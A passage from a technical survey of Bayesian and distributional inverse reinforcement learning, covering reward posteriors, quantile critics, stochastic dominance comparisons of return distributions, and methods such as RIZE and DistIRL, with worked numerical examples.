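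Many methods that do not look Bayesian make the same choice implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir show that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, an early IRL algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the point to most non-Bayesian IRL algorithms, with different priors and likelihoods. It also reports an objection to summarising the posterior by its mean, which can favour behaviour the expert never showed. For example, suppose one candidate reward function gives three actions the values 3, 0 and 2, another gives them 0, 3 and 2, and the expert took the first two actions five times each. The candidates are equally probable, and their mean gives the actions 1.5, 1.5 and 2, which favours the third.

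For continuous states, QVIRL needs a prior over whole functions. Bajgar and colleagues set the prior's initial standard deviation to 50 for a simulated moon landing and 1 for a simulated motorway, to roughly match the size of the rewards. With real recordings, nobody knows that size. The continuous version also has a coefficient that sets the weight of the KL term relative to the likelihood, a weight that Bayes' rule would otherwise fix.

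The rationality coefficient $\beta$ has a similar problem. The likelihood contains only the product $\beta Q^*$, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward predicts the same choices, and only the prior on the size of rewards can separate the two. Most methods require the analyst to supply a value. To test the effect of a wrong value, Bajgar and colleagues generated experts with four values of $\beta$ and trained QVIRL on each under all four assumed values, in 30 repetitions. They compared the probabilities that the learner and the expert gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one. In general, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. This fits the four-choice example, in which a higher $\beta$ led to a stronger conclusion from the same record.

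An analyst can also replace the Boltzmann model. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) sets up a joint prior over rewards and policies and leaves open how a reward leads to a policy. Other models assume that the expert is rational except for occasional lapses.

The final choice is where to compare the inferred rewards with the prior. In a small, known gridworld, QVIRL compares them at every state. In a continuous environment, it can compare them only at the transitions it has, and the posterior is trained only there. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding auxiliary states outside the expert's demonstrations. These can come from running the learner's policy, which an offline learner cannot do, or from a second recorded dataset.

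When they have only recorded transitions, ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL make a further approximation. The Bellman equation averages over possible next states, but a log usually contains only one outcome for each move, so these methods use that outcome in place of the average. Suppose a mouse is about to enter a port worth 1.5 through a door that jams one time in five and ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of stepping towards the door is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.08$ if the step itself carries no reward. The estimated reward for the step is $1.08 - 0.9 \times 1.5 = -0.27$ when the door opens and 1.08 when it jams. Weighted by probability, these average to the correct reward of 0, but the prior is applied to each estimate separately, so differences due to chance are treated as differences in reward.

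### Ensembles and confidence intervals

A simpler way to get a spread of rewards is to train an ensemble by running an ordinary IRL method several times, from different random starting points or on different subsets of the demonstrations. The differences between the learned rewards capture some of the uncertainty due to limited data, but they can miss uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. If every run penalizes large rewards, as is common, then with enough data every run will assign the mouse's ports the same payoffs, 0.17 and −0.19. The ensemble would then show no uncertainty, although the true payoffs are 1.5 and 1.

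*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) searches for several different reward functions that are consistent with the demonstrations, but doesn't assign them probabilities. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does estimate probabilities, and reduces the amount of planning needed. It finds optimal policies for a collection of reward functions and uses them to estimate how likely the demonstrations are under a given reward function. So far, this works only for very small problems.

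A confidence interval requires no prior. It comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value at a stated rate over repeated recordings. For the mouse, 80 right turns in 100 runs with $\beta = 5$ give an estimated payoff gap of $\ln(80/20)/5 = 0.277$, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.38. No finite interval has this guarantee for the right port's payoff alone, because every value fits some payoff on the left. A Bayesian method would report a finite interval for that payoff, but its width would come from the prior. Confidence intervals for rewards are therefore meaningful only for quantities that the choices determine, or after an added assumption, such as a known payoff at one port.

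### Rewards inferred from language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to large language models. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learned from people's preferences scores the output. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's objective to this setting. The difficulty it identifies in AVRIL is that the reward keeps changing as the Q-values are learned, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning fits Q-values to a fixed reward. A method that keeps AVRIL's single Q-function may produce similarly narrow intervals.

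*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats the trained model as the expert and computes a posterior over the rewards that would explain its behaviour. It tracks how the posterior narrows as evidence arrives, then tests whether the inferred reward can train a policy through RLHF. Narrowing alone would be weak support for the inferred reward, since AVRIL's posterior in the nine-state gridworld was narrow and wrong. The training test is stronger evidence that the reward is useful, but several different rewards could pass it.

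## Estimating and comparing return distributions from recorded data

Each sample from the reward posterior assigns a reward to every state and action, but a policy's return can still vary by chance under the same reward function. Estimating the policy's return distribution means working out how often each return occurs.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $Z^\pi(s,a)$ be the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Its distribution satisfies

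$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z^\pi(s',a'),$$

where the transition function supplies the next state $s'$ and the policy supplies the next action $a'$. The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. Taking the mean of both sides gives an ordinary Bellman equation for the policy's Q-value.

In the earlier example, a mouse steps towards a port with a reward of 1.5 behind a door that jams one time in five. Its return is 1.35 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the Q-value is 1.08, a return the mouse never receives. If the port instead gives a reward of 3 on half of the visits and nothing on the others, the return is 2.7 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The Q-value is still 1.08, but the variance rises from 0.29 to 1.75.

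For a fixed policy, one can start from any guess at the distributions and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The guesses converge because each application brings any two guesses closer together in Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the proof to Bellemare and colleagues.

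The reward distribution can't be recovered from the equation by subtraction, the way ValueWalk recovers rewards from Q-values. With the reliable port, the reward for the step is exactly 0, but subtracting an independent draw of $0.9\,Z^\pi(s',a')$ from a draw of $Z^\pi(s,a)$ gives a result with the right mean, 0, and a variance of 0.58. The return distributions of successive states don't record which returns belong to the same run, so the randomness of the reward can't be determined from them alone.

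### What a quantile critic stores

A critic is the part of a learning system that estimates returns. An ordinary critic stores one number for each state and action, the mean. A quantile critic stores $N$ numbers, called atoms, and gives each a probability of $1/N$. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) shows that the atoms fit a distribution best, in Wasserstein distance, at its quantiles for the levels

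$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}.$$

The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value below which a fraction $\tau$ of the returns fall. With two atoms, the levels are 0.25 and 0.75.

Quantile regression finds these values by penalising errors unequally. For a target return $z$ and an atom $\theta$ at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z-\theta) & \text{if } z \ge \theta,\\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta - z) & \text{if } z < \theta. \end{cases}$$

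At $\tau = 0.25$, the loss is three times as large when the atom is too high as when it is too low by the same amount. The atom therefore converges to the point where a quarter of the targets lie below it.

Suppose a critic stores the atoms 2 and 6 for some state and action. A recorded transition earns a reward of 1 under the candidate reward function, and the critic's atoms for the next state and action are 0 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two targets are $1 + 0 = 1$ and $1 + 9 = 10$. Each target above an atom pushes it up by $\tau$, and each target below pushes it down by $1-\tau$. The critic averages the pushes and multiplies them by a step size, here 1:

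- The lower atom moves by $(0.25 - 0.75)/2 = -0.25$, from 2 to 1.75.
- The upper atom moves by $(0.75 - 0.25)/2 = +0.25$, from 6 to 6.25.

With smaller steps and the same targets, the atoms would eventually reach 1 and 10. Many implementations use the Huber form of the loss, which is a squared error near zero. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) explains this change as a way to improve the gradients for small errors.

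*A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that minimising the Wasserstein distance directly gives biased gradients when they are computed from samples, whereas the quantile loss has the same minimiser and unbiased gradients. For example, suppose the critic is trained on one sampled return at a time. The Wasserstein distance from the atoms to a single return is their average distance from that return, and on average this is smallest when every atom sits at the median return.

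A quantile critic can describe the worst outcomes poorly. In the earlier example, the policy had ten equally likely returns, of which the worst two were −20 and −4, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ was −12. If the critic has five atoms, the lowest represents those two returns, and any value between them minimises its loss, so using that atom to estimate the CVaR could give an error of as much as 8. Like VaR, the atom needn't change if the worst return becomes much worse. Ten atoms would fix this example, but the critic cannot learn about rare disasters missing from a dataset of only ten trajectories, however many atoms it has.

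### Adding doubt about the reward

The critic's targets depend on which reward function the analyst assumes. To include doubt about the reward, draw a reward function from the reward posterior, draw a return under it, and repeat. The law of total variance splits the spread of the resulting returns:

$$\text{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\text{Var}(Z \mid R)\big] + \text{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]\big).$$

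For example, suppose two reward functions are equally likely. A policy has a mean return of 10 under one and 4 under the other, with a standard deviation of 2 under each. The first term is $2^2 = 4$. Each mean is 3 away from their average of 7, so the second term is $3^2 = 9$, and the total variance is 13. Learning the true reward function would remove the 9 but leave the 4, which comes from chance.

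An analyst who draws only one return for each reward function can estimate the total variance of 13, but cannot separate the 9 due to differences between reward functions from the 4 due to chance. With $K$ returns per reward function, the average returns have variance $9 + 4/K$, because averaging reduces the variance due to chance but does not eliminate it. At $K = 4$ the variance is 10, and the analyst has to subtract the 1 still due to chance to recover the 9.

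The variance also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. If the return is normally distributed under each reward function, the combined distribution has two peaks, and the average of its worst 5% of returns is 0.49. For a single normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 13, that average would be −0.44.

Some of the variation between reward functions doesn't matter for choosing a policy. Under the three pairs of payoffs that fitted the mouse's turns equally well, turning right returns about 0.32, 1.22 or 2.11, and turning left returns 0, 0.9 or 1.8. Both returns vary widely, but turning right always returns about 0.315 more than turning left. Comparing two policies therefore requires scoring both under the same sampled reward function. If each were scored under a separate sample, the variation in returns could hide a nearly certain difference between the policies.

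### When the transitions are unknown

The expert's return distribution under any candidate reward function is comparatively easy to estimate, because this only requires adding up the rewards along each recorded trajectory, without a model of the environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the estimates for all reward functions at once within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps.

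A policy that differs from the expert's may reach states that the recordings don't cover. An early response was to learn a model of the transitions and discourage the policy from relying on it where data are thin. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, train an ensemble of models on recorded transitions and turn its uncertainty into a penalty $u(s,a)$. They then solve two nested problems:

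1. For a given reward function $r$, find the policy that does best in the learned model when each step earns $r(s,a) - u(s,a)$ plus a bonus for randomness in the policy.
2. Adjust $r$ to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible under that policy.

The algorithm alternates one step of policy improvement with one step of reward adjustment to avoid solving the inner problem from scratch. On simulated robots, it did better than the offline IRL and imitation methods tested against it, especially with few demonstrations.

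Their analysis also shows that the error in the likelihood depends on how wrong the model is at the states and actions the expert visits, so the transition data need to cover those but not the whole environment. This guarantee is about explaining the expert's choices, and it doesn't establish how a different policy would perform elsewhere or what the reward is there.

The penalty has two drawbacks for estimating return distributions. The inner policy depends only on $r - u$, so a sufficiently flexible reward model could cancel the penalty by raising $r$ wherever $u$ is large. Penalised returns are also deliberately low. If two models predict returns of 2 and 10 for an action, subtracting their standard deviation of 4 from their mean of 6 gives 2, which leaves out the possibility of a return of 10.

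In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) approximate a posterior over the dynamics with an ensemble, run the policy separately in models drawn from it, and collect the returns. They use the median return to estimate the policy's value and the variance of the returns to measure how uncertain that estimate is. Each ensemble member predicts a normal distribution for the next state. The average of the members' variances represents randomness in the transitions, and the variance of their means represents uncertainty about the dynamics.

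To judge the ensemble, they use the posterior information loss $I$, the average KL divergence between the true dynamics and models drawn from the posterior. For normal predictions with known variances, it equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the disagreement between members, each scaled by the noise. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the ensemble is overconfident. They also prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

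$$2\,\mathcal{R}_{\max} \sup_\pi \sqrt{1 - e^{-I^\pi/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ is the largest possible shortfall and the supremum covers all policies. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is below $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ only if $I^\pi$ stays under about 0.003 for every policy, so it is informative only for very accurate models.

Expert demonstrations are a harder case than the broad-coverage datasets Fellows and colleagues collected for their tests, because experts tend to repeat a narrow range of behaviour. Fellows and colleagues also estimate the model's error on the recorded data, so a policy that reaches situations outside those data can perform worse than the estimate suggests. They acknowledge that value estimates are biased when coverage is limited, and expect disagreement within the ensemble to reveal the problem. This works only if the ensemble's members disagree in situations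 the data don't cover. Their data also include rewards, which an IRL dataset lacks, so the reward posterior has to supply them.

Drawing a reward function and a dynamics model independently can produce a spread of returns that the evidence doesn't support, because the inferred reward depends on the assumed dynamics. Suppose the left port is known to be worth 1, and the mouse knows how reliable the right-hand door is but the analyst doesn't. If the door never jams, the mouse's turns imply a right-hand payoff of 1.5. If it jams one time in five, they imply $1.5/0.8 = 1.875$. Either way, the expected return from turning right is 1.215. Independent draws can also pair the smaller payoff with the faulty door, which gives 0.97, or the larger payoff with the good door, which gives 1.52. Drawing the dynamics first, and then a reward function from the posterior that assumes those dynamics, avoids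 these mismatches.

### Matching two distributions and ranking them

Once there are return distributions for the expert and the learner, there are several ways to compare them. Write $F_E(z)$ and $F_L(z)$ for the probabilities that their returns are at most $z$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between these two curves:

$$W_1 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F_E(z) - F_L(z)|\,dz .$$

One can compute the Wasserstein-1 distance between two samples of equal size by sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the absolute differences. If the expert's returns are {3, 3} and the learner's are {1, 5}, the distance is $(2+2)/2 = 2$, although both means are 3.

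The expert's distribution first-order stochastically dominates the learner's if $F_E(z) \le F_L(z)$ for every $z$, which means that the expert is never more likely to fall below a threshold. Wu and colleagues use an equivalent condition: everyone who prefers more to less, whatever their attitude to risk, would find the expert's distribution at least as good. The extent to which dominance fails is

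$$V = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; F_E(z) - F_L(z)\big)\,dz .$$

For sorted samples, this is the amount by which the learner's return exceeds the expert's, averaged over all pairs, with a pair counted as zero if the learner's return is not higher. In the example, 1 doesn't exceed 3 and 5 exceeds 3 by 2, so the average violation is $(0+2)/2 = 1$.

| Learner's returns (expert's are 3, 3) | Expert's mean minus learner's | Wasserstein-1 distance | Violation of dominance by the expert |
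|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the expert's and learner's return distributions can be the same whether the learner always does worse than the expert, always does better, or sometimes does each. It measures only how far apart the distributions are, regardless of which is the expert's. Stochastic dominance ranks the distributions, so swapping them can change the result. Let $V$ be the extent to which the expert fails to dominate the learner, and $V'$ the extent to which the learner fails to dominate the expert. Then $W_1 = V + V'$, and the expert's mean return minus the learner's is $V' - V$.

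Dominance often gives no ranking. Someone who dislikes risk prefers {3, 3} to {1, 5}, while someone who needs a return of at least 4 prefers {1, 5}, so neither dominates. *Beyond Expectations* gives this as one reason machine learning has made little use of stochastic dominance, because a partial order cannot in general pick the best policy. The violation $V$ avoids this problem by measuring how far dominance fails, and a smoother penalty makes it easier to optimise. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues use a smoother penalty with language models to push the distribution of rewards for preferred answers above that for rejected ones.

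The appropriate comparison depends on what the learner is trying to find. If the reward is known and the aim is to imitate the expert's attitude to risk, the learner's return distribution should match the expert's. If the reward is unknown, IRL looks for one under which the expert does at least as well as the learner, which requires ranking the two distributions. For this reason, Wu and colleagues base their reward-learning loss on the violation $V$.

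### Matching the expert's returns when the reward is known

Given the reward function, Lazzati and Metelli's method searches for a policy whose return distribution is as close as possible to the expert's in Wasserstein distance. A distance of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the mean returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the CVaRs by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. The guarantee for the tail is therefore weak when $\alpha$ is small. For example, at $\alpha = 0.05$, a distance of 0.1 allows the CVaRs to differ by up to 2.

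Stricter measures can require far too much data. Total variation distance compares the probability of each exact return, so a guaranteed return of 3 is as far from a guaranteed return of 3.01 as from one of 300. Lazzati and Metelli construct problems with $S$ states and $H$ steps in which even $(S-1)^{H-1} - 1$ demonstrations (9,999 for 11 states and 5 steps) are too few to get reliably close to the expert's return distribution in total variation.

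Most imitation methods produce a Markovian policy, which chooses an action using only the current state and time step. Such a policy can match the expert's expected return by visiting every state-action pair as often as the expert does, but it can't always match the expert's full return distribution.

Suppose a door sends a mouse with equal probability to a room with a drink worth 1 or to an empty room. Both rooms lead to a final room, where the mouse can take a drink worth 1 or leave. The expert mouse drinks there only if it hasn't had a drink yet, so its undiscounted return is always 1. A Markovian policy cannot take the earlier drink into account. If it drinks in the final room with probability $p$, its return is 0 with probability $(1-p)/2$, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability $p/2$. The Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the expert's is $(1-p)/2 + p/2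 = 0.5$ for every $p$, even at $p = 1/2$, where the mean returns are equal. Lazzati and Metelli prove in general that a gap of at least 0.5 can arise within three steps.

Remembering the whole history would solve this, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli show that the policy needs to remember only the reward it has collected so far. For each combination of state, step and accumulated reward, their policy chooses each action as often as the expert did in that situation. This policy has exactly the expert's return distribution. Accumulated reward can still take very many values, so they round each reward to a grid of spacing $\theta$. Rounding adds an error of at most $H\theta$. A finer grid lowers this bound but requires more memory.

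RS-BC and RS-KT are two algorithms for learning a policy whose return distribution matches the expert's. RS-BC, which suits the offline setting, counts the expert's actions for each combination of state, step and accumulated reward, and needs no transition model. RS-KT requires the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations, then uses linear programming to find the policy with the closest distribution. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, the number of demonstrations that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows, up to logarithmic factors, as $SAH^6/\varepsilon^3$ for RS-BC and $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ for RS-KT. The RS-KT bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

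The simulations used 50 small generated environments, each with two states, two actions, five steps and an expert that chose actions based on its history. They compared the paper's algorithms with behavioural cloning and MIMIC-MD, an imitation method that uses known transitions. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each method's return distribution and the expert's.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
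|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The Markovian methods' error levelled off at about 0.07, however many demonstrations they had. When the expert itself was Markovian, behavioural cloning did best, with an error of 0.003 at 10,000 demonstrations, because the non-Markovian methods' extra memory only spread the data more thinly. With a coarse grid spacing of 0.5 instead of 0.05, RS-KT's error never fell below 0.1.

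Knowing the transitions helps most in large environments. With 300 states and five actions, increasing the number of demonstrations from 20 to 10,000 barely changed RS-BC's error, which went from 0.169 to 0.166, while the error in RS-KT's initial estimate of the expert's returns fell from 0.169 to 0.008. Lazzati and Metelli didn't run the linear program at this size, but they argue that the final error would be at most twice that of the initial estimate. An offline learner without a good transition model doesn't get this advantage.

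All the tests used artificial environments with finitely many states and a known reward. For an unknown reward, Lazzati and Metelli propose matching the expert's distribution under the worst-case reward function. They prove that a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough if the transitions are known, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

### Dominance across a range of reward functions

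Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, also allow for many possible rewards, but they want the learner's distribution to dominate that of the demonstrations. They are concerned that when demonstrators want different things, a policy that does well on average may serve none of them in the way they demonstrated.

Suppose one recorded drive scores 4 for speed and 0 for comfort, and another scores 0 for speed and 4 for comfort. A compromise policy that always scores 3 on both has a higher average return than these demonstrations for any positive weighting of speed and comfort. But it doesn't dominate them for a passenger who cares only about speed, because its returns are {3, 3} and theirs are {0, 4}. A policy that alternates between (4, 1) and (1, 4) dominates the demonstrations for every positive weighting, although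 it averages 2.5 on each feature, which is lower than the compromise's 3.

The alternating policy succeeds because we can pair each of its drives with a recorded drive that it equals or beats on both counts, so the same pairs work for every weighting. Farajzadeh and colleagues also define their objective over pairs of trajectories. They match the learner's trajectories with the demonstrations using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, and report theoretical and experimental benefits.

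Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, had earlier set a harder target, a policy that beats every demonstration on every measure or comes as close as possible. For the two drives, that would mean scoring 4 on both speed and comfort, which may be impossible for a real car.

The result also depends on which reward functions are in the range. If the range includes both a reward function and its negative, dominance under both requires the two return distributions to be identical. Dominance under every conceivable reward is therefore the same as matching under every one. Ranking differs from matching only if the analyst can rule out some rewards, for example by assuming that nobody prefers discomfort.

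### RIZE: a return distribution with a fixed reward

Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, infer a reward using a quantile critic. The critic estimates the distribution of the return, including a bonus for randomness in the policy. RIZE averages the quantiles to get $Q(s,a)$ and then subtracts:

$$R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the randomness bonus. The subtraction is valid because it uses only means, which is also why it gives one number for each state and action instead of a reward distribution.

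Training raises this reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. To keep it from growing without limit, RIZE pulls it towards one target value $\lambda_E$ on the expert's data and another, $\lambda_\pi$, on the learner's. Earlier methods fixed such targets in advance, for example at +1 and −1, whereas RIZE adjusts them during training. If $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which expert and learner visit a state-action pair, and $c$ is the strength of the pull, the best reward for that pair is

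$$\frac{\rho_E - \rho_\pi}{2c\,(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)} + \frac{\rho_E \lambda_E + \rho_\pi \lambda_\pi}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and targets of 10 and 5, a pair that only the expert visits has a reward of 11, and one that only the learner visits has a reward of 4. As the learner improves, the difference shrinks. Once the learner visits every pair as often as the expert does, the two targets coincide and the reward is the same constant on every pair the expert visits. The reward has then served its purpose as a training signal, but it contains no information about which of those pairs the expert was trying to reach.

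Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested RIZE on five simulated robots and a robotic hand that hammers a nail, with three or ten demonstrations. RIZE had the best overall scores and was the only method to master the humanoid robot, the hardest of the walking tasks. They leave open whether the training procedure always converges. RIZE isn't offline, because it needs to run the learner's policy in the environment. Since both the policy and the reward depend only on the critic's mean, high scores on these tasks aren't evidence that the rest of the estimated distribution is accurate.

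## Learning a reward law by comparing whole return distributions

RIZE uses only the mean of its estimated return distribution, so it learns a single number for each state and action. DistIRL, which Wu and colleagues presented orally at ICML in July 2026, uses the whole return distribution to infer a reward law.

In DistIRL, a neural network with weights $\phi$ takes a state and an action and outputs the parameters of a reward distribution $q_\phi(r \mid s,a)$. Depending on the task, this distribution is normal, skew-normal (a bell curve with an extra parameter that lengthens one tail) or represented by a list of quantiles. To simulate a return, the method draws a new reward from this distribution at every step and sums the discounted rewards. Wu and colleagues note that any family of distributions will work if its log-density or quantile function is differentiable, and they suggest heavy-tailed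 ones for tasks where rare events dominate the return.

### Replacing a difference in means

DistIRL modifies maximum entropy IRL, which solves

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_E[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) + \psi(r).$$

The first two terms are the learner's and the expert's expected rewards. $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is a bonus for randomness in the policy, and $\psi(r)$ is a penalty that keeps the reward moderate. The minimisation finds a reward under which the expert does better than the current learner, and the maximisation then improves the learner under that reward. The expectations depend only on mean rewards, so doubling the variance of a reward law would change neither.

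Wu and colleagues replace the difference in means with $V$, the extent to which the expert's return distribution fails to dominate the learner's. They compute it from quantiles:

$$V = \int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; F_L^{-1}(v) - F_E^{-1}(v)\big)\,dv .$$

An earlier version of the paper also gives $V$ in terms of cumulative distributions, but it swaps the expert and the learner. The conference version corrects this.

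Suppose the expert always chooses one port and the learner always chooses another. Both reward laws are normal with mean 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the expert's port and 3 for the learner's. Although the means are equal, the learner's quantiles are higher at every level above the median, and $V = 0.40 \times (3-1) = 0.80$. Training can reduce $V$ by bringing the two standard deviations closer together or by raising the mean of the expert's port. Raising that mean to 2 would reduce $V$ to 0.40.

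If the two standard deviations are swapped, $V$ is still 0.80, because the learner's quantiles are then higher below the median. The loss therefore favours equal spreads but cannot identify which port is more variable. That information must come from the policy step, which needs an assumption about the expert's attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues likewise describe risk sensitivity mainly as a mechanism that makes it possible to learn the reward distribution.

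### From a loss to a distribution over rewards

To learn $\phi$, Wu and colleagues turn the loss into a likelihood with an energy-based model, in which a lower "energy" means a higher probability:

$$p(D \mid r) \propto e^{-V(\pi, r)} .$$

A reward with $V = 0$ has a weight of 1, and one with $V = 0.8$ has a weight of 0.45. Multiplying by a prior $p_0(r)$, usually a standard normal, gives a posterior. Computing it exactly is intractable, so they use variational inference. The evidence lower bound with its sign reversed gives the objective for the reward:

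$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[V(\pi, r)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q_\phi(r \mid s,a)\,\|\,p_0(r)\big).$$

The second term is 0 if the learned distribution equals the prior. A normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has a KL divergence of 2 from the prior, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 has a divergence of 2.9. The paper's settings include a "reward regularization" of 0.01, which is probably the weight on the KL term. If so, training penalises departures from the prior a hundredth as much as the derivation implies. The implementation also keeps rewards within a fixed range, such as 0 to 2 in a gridworld and −10 to 10 for simulated robots.

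### Choosing one risk measure

For a fixed reward law, the policy step should maximise $V$. Wu and colleagues consider this intractable because $V$ includes only the quantiles at which the learner's return exceeds the expert's, and those quantiles change with the policy and aren't observable during training. $V$ also gives no direction for improving the policy when the learner is clearly worse than the expert at every quantile, because $V$ is then 0 and small improvements leave it at 0.

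They therefore replace the changing set of quantiles with fixed weights. A distortion risk measure $M$ is an average of a distribution's quantiles, with weights that the analyst chooses in advance. The expert's returns don't depend on the learner's policy, so they drop out, which leaves

$$\max_\pi\; M(Z^\pi) + \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The default is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. In terms of quantiles,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(v)\,dv .$$

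This direct definition is safer to use than the one in the paper's table of risk measures. The table correctly describes CVaR as the average of the worst outcomes, but gives the distortion function $\xi(v) = \min(v/\alpha, 1)$. The paper's general formula weights quantiles by the slope of $1 - \xi(1-v)$, which for this function puts all the weight on the best fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In the earlier list of ten returns, the worst two were −20 and −4 and the best two were 8 and 10. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the printed formulas therefore give 9 instead of −12. This looks like a slip in notation, since the surrounding text refers to low returns.

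The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the risk measure $M$ of its return. Suppose a mouse chooses once between a left port that always pays 1 and a right port whose payoff is normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. If $M$ is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, the right port's value is $1.5 - 2.06 = -0.56$, so the mouse chooses left 83% of the time. If $M$ were the mean, the mouse would choose right 62% of the time.

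Wu and colleagues prove that one return distribution dominates another if it scores at least as high on every distortion risk measure. They acknowledge that a single measure gives a weaker guarantee, and describe their objective as an approximation focused on the user's chosen notion of risk. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy step uses only the worst 5% of returns.

The two steps also no longer optimise the same quantity. For example, suppose the expert's returns are {3, 3} and the learner's change from {1, 5} to {2, 3}. The learner's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ rises from 1 to 2, which is an improvement under the policy step's objective. But $V$, which the original policy step was meant to increase, falls from 1 to 0. Results about max-min problems with a single objective therefore don't automatically apply to DistIRL.

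### The training loop

Each iteration has six steps:

1. Take a batch of 512 recorded states and actions.
2. At each recorded state, sample an action from the current policy and a reward for that action from $q_\phi$. Also sample a reward for the action the expert took.
3. Add up the discounted rewards to obtain sample returns for the learner and the expert.
4. Update a critic with 200 quantiles by quantile regression.
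5. Move the policy towards actions with a high CVaR, while the entropy bonus keeps it partly random.
6. Change $\phi$ to reduce $V$ plus the KL term.

The method repeats this 5,000 times. It needs neither a transition model nor a second dataset, unlike the approach of Zeng and colleagues.

The difficulties below follow from the paper's equations and are not taken from published criticism. Wu and colleagues acknowledge some of them, as noted.

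### One distribution in two roles

In the derivation, $r$ is a single unknown reward function and $q_\phi$ approximates the posterior over it. The objective would then require computing $V$ separately for each sampled function and averaging the results. But the algorithm draws a new reward at every step before it computes $V$. The loss therefore already depends on the whole of $q_\phi$, so the expectation in front of it has no effect.

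These two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose the expert takes one action ten times and the learner takes another ten times, with no discounting. Each action's reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0.3 for the expert's action and 0 for the learner's. With new draws at each step, the returns have means of 3 and 0 and the same standard deviation of 3.2, so the expert's distribution dominates and $V = 0$. If each action instead has one fixed but unknown reward, the learner's return is higher in 42% of draws, and the average of $V$ is 4.3. Narrowing both reward distributions would reduce this average, but the $V$ that the algorithm computes would stay at 0.

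Wu and colleagues seem to intend DistIRL to learn a reward law, since their summary for general readers gives examples of rewards that vary by chance. In an appendix, they also contrast it with Bayesian IRL, which they say represents uncertainty about a reward's parameters without recovering the shape of the underlying distribution. However, in the abstract they describe the method as modelling "uncertainty over reward functions", and they derive a posterior.

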